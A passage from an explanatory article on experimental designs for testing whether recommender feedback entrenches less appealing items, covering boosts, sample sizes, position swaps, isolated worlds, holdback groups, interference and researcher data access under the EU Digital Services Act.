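| Lasting effect among equals | Gains daily plays | Ahead | Behind |
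| Entrenchment | Gains daily plays | Ahead | Ahead |

The entries describe averages over many pairs, compared with pairs that had no boost. An experiment that compares only equally good items, like the one with random gifts on Kickstarter, can't distinguish the last two rows.

How long to wait before measuring the boosted items' advantage should depend on how long the items matter, which may be a day for a news post and years for a song. Measuring more than once helps distinguish a permanent lead from a slow decline. If the advantage is 40 percent after one month, 20 percent after two and 10 percent after three, it is shrinking toward zero.

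An artificial boost may not behave like natural luck. The café in the opening example gave song A ten plays, whereas a boost supplies impressions, many of which nobody clicks. On YouTube Music, a boost for new releases faded within days, partly because separate rules demote items that many people see without clicking. A boost may therefore fade because of such rules, while the same platform might still preserve the lead of a song that got its early plays by chance. Showing the boosted items to people who are likely to play them would be closer to natural luck.

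Only the platform can adjust exposure directly, but a record label or publisher could run a rougher experiment. It could advertise a random half of its new releases for a week, then track the sales of both halves after the ads stop.

### How many items the test needs

Popularity varies so much between items that a boost experiment needs a large sample. Researchers usually analyse the logarithm of plays, so that a few hits don't dominate the average. Suppose the natural logarithm of plays has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 2, which means that an item one standard deviation above the average has about seven times the typical number of plays. If the lasting effect $\delta$ is 0.2 on this scale, boosted items end up with about 22 percent more plays. The number of items needed in each group is

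$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 4}{0.04} \approx 1{,}600$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it exists (80 percent power). Detecting an effect half as large would require four times as many items, or about 6,300 per group. If blind scores explain half of the variation in log plays, adjusting for them cuts the number needed per group from 1,600 to about 800. Items with no plays need special treatment, because zero has no logarithm.

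These numbers are enough to detect a lasting effect but not necessarily entrenchment. Suppose the weaker item leads in 30 percent of pairs without a boost. If the two items' plays vary independently, a lasting gain of 22 percent for the weaker one raises this share to only 32.5 percent, because most weaker items trail by far more than that. Detecting the difference would take about 5,400 pairs in each group, boosted and unboosted. Detecting a rise from 30 to 60 percent would take only about 40 pairs in each group. A platform could therefore rule out severe entrenchment with a small experiment, but ruling out a mild form would require a much larger one.

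### Swapping neighbouring places

A platform can also swap two neighbouring items in a list for a random share of visitors. Comparing an item's clicks in both positions shows how many the higher position adds, and comparing the two items' clicks in the same position shows which is more appealing.

The same clicks can be used to measure the jump in the influence curve where the lead switches between items. In the two-item list, A, the less appealing item, would get 57 percent of the pair's clicks when ahead and 25 percent when behind. If the less appealing item gets more than 50 percent when it is ahead, that is evidence that entrenchment is possible, and less than 50 percent is evidence against it. Distinguishing 57 percent from 50 takes about 400 clicks, but distinguishing 52 from 50 takes about 4,900.

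Random swaps can measure this jump more precisely than ordinary records can. In their experiments on binary choices, Gelastopoulos and colleagues grouped people's decisions into intervals ten percentage points wide, and acknowledge that a curve may rise above the diagonal in only part of an interval. Swapping two items lets the software show both orders without changing the items' past clicks. If the site displays counts, it can swap the positions for some visitors and the counts for others to separate the influence of position from that of the displayed counts.

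Swapping two items for a single page view shows how visitors respond, but not whether the new order lasts. To test whether it lasts, the platform would have to exchange the two items' ranking data once, for everyone, and then leave the ranking alone. Suppose that three months later 90 percent of undisturbed pairs are still in their original order. If 85 percent of the swapped pairs have also kept their new order, then an item's place depends largely on its history. If only 10 percent have, nearly all the swapped pairs have returned to their original order. Blind scores would then show how many of the surviving swaps favour the weaker item.

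Each swap covers only one step. An item 5,000 places down never appears beside the leader, and a personalised feed may have no shared order to change. Platforms can run both versions. Outside researchers can use a browser extension to reorder a page for volunteers, but this method works only for the short version because a few hundred volunteers won't generate enough clicks to change the platform's ranking.

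### Running several worlds at once

The most direct way to test whether luck decides which items become popular is to repeat the competition among them. A platform would randomly divide its users into separate groups, or "worlds". Each world would start with the same new items and no past data, and would keep its own counts, rankings and trained models. If the more appealing item ends up ahead in every world, that is evidence against entrenchment. If a weaker item takes a lasting lead in only some worlds, chance early events must have caused that lead.

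An experiment with few worlds can easily miss entrenchment. If luck puts the weaker item ahead for good in 20 percent of worlds, the chance of seeing at least one such case is 36 percent with two worlds and 83 percent with eight. Following many pairs of items partly compensates for having few worlds, but outcomes within the same world are not fully independent.

Researchers can build worlds of this kind on their own websites, as the Music Lab did. Others can also use the Music Lab's data to test new ideas without recruiting participants. The data include the order of songs on each participant's screen and the time of every play and download. In the experiment with inverted charts, people downloaded an average of 1.4 songs each when the counts were true and 1.1 when they were inverted, which gives a rough idea of how much a misleading ranking can harm users.

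Isolated worlds are harder to run on large platforms. Ranganathan and colleagues explain that companies can't train a large ranking model on the data from a small experimental group. Their own tests at YouTube Music were therefore "off-policy", meaning that the tested models also learned from responses to other versions of the ranking. A world with 1 percent of users also collects clicks at a hundredth of the usual rate, so a correction that takes a week on the full platform could take about two years. Many items would fade before then, and the test would exaggerate entrenchment. News coverage and conversations between users carry hits from one world into another, which makes the test understate entrenchment.

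### Holding some users back

A holdback group is a small random set of users who don't receive a change that everyone else gets. Aridor and colleagues report that Netflix runs such tests periodically to measure its long-term progress. Freezing the software, as in the 2025 test described earlier, shows what the updates achieved, but it may not stop the feedback from popularity, because an old version can still learn from new plays. To isolate the feedback, a platform would also have to freeze the popularity data or show items to the holdback group in random order.

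Showing some users the items in random order gives every item the same chance to be seen by them. Suppose song A leads the main ranking for six months, but users who see the random order consistently click song B more often. This would be good evidence of entrenchment, particularly if A's early lead was unrelated to its appeal. If the items that lead the main ranking also do best in random order, the ranking is probably not keeping weaker items at the top.

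Such a test works only for a limited set of items. If the random group supplies 100,000 impressions a day and the catalogue holds a million songs, each song gets one impression every ten days. With 500 songs, each gets 200 a day, and the platform can tell a click rate of 15 percent from one of 10 percent in about three and a half days. Telling 11 percent from 10 percent would take about 74 days. If the 500 are all current leaders, the test leaves out good songs that are already ranked too low to be seen much, so some should come from a random sample of the rest.

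People in the random group will also have heard of the hits elsewhere. This familiarity can raise a hit's click rate even in random order, which would make an entrenched song look as if it deserved its rank. These users also get worse recommendations while the test runs, so platforms have a reason to keep it small and short. Outsiders can't run the test on an existing platform.

### When test groups affect each other

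In recommender experiments, unlike most others, what happens to one group often affects the other. Statisticians call this interference, and it can make an effect look larger or smaller than it is.

Competition between items exaggerates the measured effect of a boost. Suppose 100 songs get 100 plays a day each, and the platform boosts half of them. If the boosted songs rise to 120 plays and total listening stays the same, the other half must fall to 80. The boosted songs now have 50 percent more plays than the rest, but only 20 percent more than they started with, and boosting all 100 would not have increased plays at all. The distortion almost vanishes if the platform boosts just one song, since a gain of 20 plays then takes only about 0.2 plays from each of the others. Comparing items within pairs also helps, because a general loss of plays affects both items in an unboosted pair about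 equally.

An experiment can underestimate entrenchment when its treatment and control groups share a recommendation model. Suppose a platform boosts a new song for a random half of its users. Their plays go into the training data, and the retrained model then recommends the song more to everyone, including the half who never saw the boost. This shrinks the difference in plays between the two halves. The difference shrinks more when the model responds more strongly to past plays, so strong feedback could look like no effect.

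Engineers at Kwai, a short-video app run by Kuaishou, dealt with part of this problem by splitting both users and creators into groups. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes their test of a system that looks for suitable viewers for each new video. If they had split only the users, a video promoted in the test group could also have appeared in the control group. They therefore assigned creators to two separate groups as well, and showed users in each group only videos from creators in the same group.

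The system matched each new video with 200 users who seemed likely to respond to it, for instance with a like or a comment. It used 2 percent of all exposures. Over a week, the first version raised the number of new videos that reached 1,000 exposures by 11.7 percent and the number that reached 10,000 by 8.4 percent. Since 200 matched users can't account for 1,000 exposures, the ordinary recommender must have supplied most of the rest. Chen and colleagues conclude that the early exposure helped the recommender discover these videos.

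This resembles the first half of a boost-and-withdraw test, and it is good evidence that early exposure can lead to more exposure later. It provides little evidence about entrenchment, because the system helped every new video in the test group and the engineers had no blind measure of appeal. The videos that took off may have been more appealing. The control group's videos also had help, because Kwai was already giving priority to new videos with few views, so the experiment compared two ways of supporting newcomers.

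Splitting creators as well as users has its own drawbacks. A test group with 5 percent of creators has a much smaller catalogue, so its recommendations may be worse for that reason alone. Even with the videos separated, a model trained on both groups can still apply patterns learned from one group to the other. Because the test assigns creators rather than single videos, it also needs a larger sample. If each creator contributes ten videos and the correlation between the log plays of any two of them is 0.1, the required sample rises from the 1,600 items per group calculated earlier to about 3,000.

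### Cut-offs, bots and outages

Outsiders can look for situations that resemble an experiment. The cutoff of a bestseller chart, for example, can serve the same purpose as the funding line in the Dutch grant study. Suppose an online shop publishes a weekly chart of its 50 best-selling books, and researchers can also get sales figures for the books just below it. If the books just inside the chart outsell those just outside it for months, and no similar gap appears between 45th and 46th place, the chart is the likely cause. If the gap disappears within weeks, the effect of being listed is temporary.

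On its own, this method can show only that making the chart has a lasting effect on books that were otherwise alike. To look for entrenchment, researchers would have to ask people to choose between books from either side of the cut-off without seeing their rankings, then follow the pairs in which the less appealing book made the chart. The cut-off must also be hard to manipulate. If publishers buy copies to push certain books into the top 50, the books on either side are no longer alike. Playlists compiled by editors are even less suitable because they usually have no numerical cut-off.

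Researchers can use bots to measure what a platform shows to accounts with a known history. They could choose pairs of items with equal blind scores but very different play counts, and record how often each item appears. This tests whether popularity brings exposure, the first premise of the entrenchment argument. But bots have no tastes, so they can't show what people would choose. Researchers could also have bots click on an item to give it an early lead, but that would be fake engagement and could harm the creators of competing items.

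An outage can briefly change the ranking. Suppose a recommender fails for a day and the site shows the newest items first. If a leading item's share of plays drops during the outage and recovers afterwards, its lead depends on the ranking. But a day is too short to show whether a better rival would eventually overtake it. A permanent change to the ranking allows a longer comparison, though other changes may happen at the same time.

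European Union law requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommender that doesn't rely on profiling users (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Researchers can compare which items lead in each version on the same day. However, a feed without profiling may still rank items by popularity, and the people who choose it may differ from those who don't. Assigning volunteers to a version at random would avoid the second problem.

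### Access to platform data under EU law

Most of the data these tests require, such as exposure logs and the results of past experiments, is available only inside the companies. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to request data from platforms and search engines that at least 10 percent of the EU's population use each month. In August 2026 the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the services covered, classifying ChatGPT as a search engine.

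Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* sets out two routes to platform data. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, makes the final decision on applications for non-public data from any listed company established in Ireland, where most of the listed companies are. For public data, such as posts that anyone can see, researchers apply directly to the platform. View counts and dates obtained this way may help researchers study charts and ranking changes, but they aren't enough by themselves to separate feedback from differences in appeal.

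A national regulator must vet researchers before they can access non-public data. Applicants can be based outside the EU, but they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must also show that they can protect the data, that they need all of it, that the project concerns "systemic risk" in the EU, and that they will publish the results free of charge.

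Nobody had obtained data through this second route by mid-September 2026. The application portal opened on 28 October 2025. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for data from social media platforms, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had still not approved any by 16 September, according to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026), which summarises a talk that Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS gave that day.

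One rejected application shows how demanding the process is. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe requesting TikTok data on paid political content around the 2024 Romanian presidential election. They applied the day the portal opened and waited about 80 working days. The Irish regulator found that they had failed five of the seven conditions. For example, they had not justified the data and time periods they wanted, or proved they were researchers, because their documents were in a language the regulator doesn't accept. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise others to treat an application as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers and data protection staff from the start.

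If regulators begin to approve requests, researchers could ask for impressions, positions and ranking scores, which would allow much better tests than public counts do. Bruns reports that researchers have also asked for data from platforms' own A/B tests, in which random groups of users see different versions of a feature. Past tests of boosts or random rankings would be especially valuable. But researchers have to know what to ask for, and platforms' data catalogues are still superficial. The rules also require platforms to document the data they hand over. *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, from the Croatian regulator HAKOM, lists change logs as part of that documentation. These logs could help researchers distinguish changes in record-keeping from changes in behaviour.

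The systemic-risk requirement may exclude many studies of entrenchment. The Act's list of risks includes harm to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public health and minors. A project on whether early luck decides which political posts voters see could plausibly qualify, but one on whether the best songs reach the top of a music feed would be harder to justify. Article 40 also covers only data a platform already holds. It doesn't let researchers make a platform boost an item, swap two places or create a holdback group, so they could at most reanalyse experiments the company had chosen to run.
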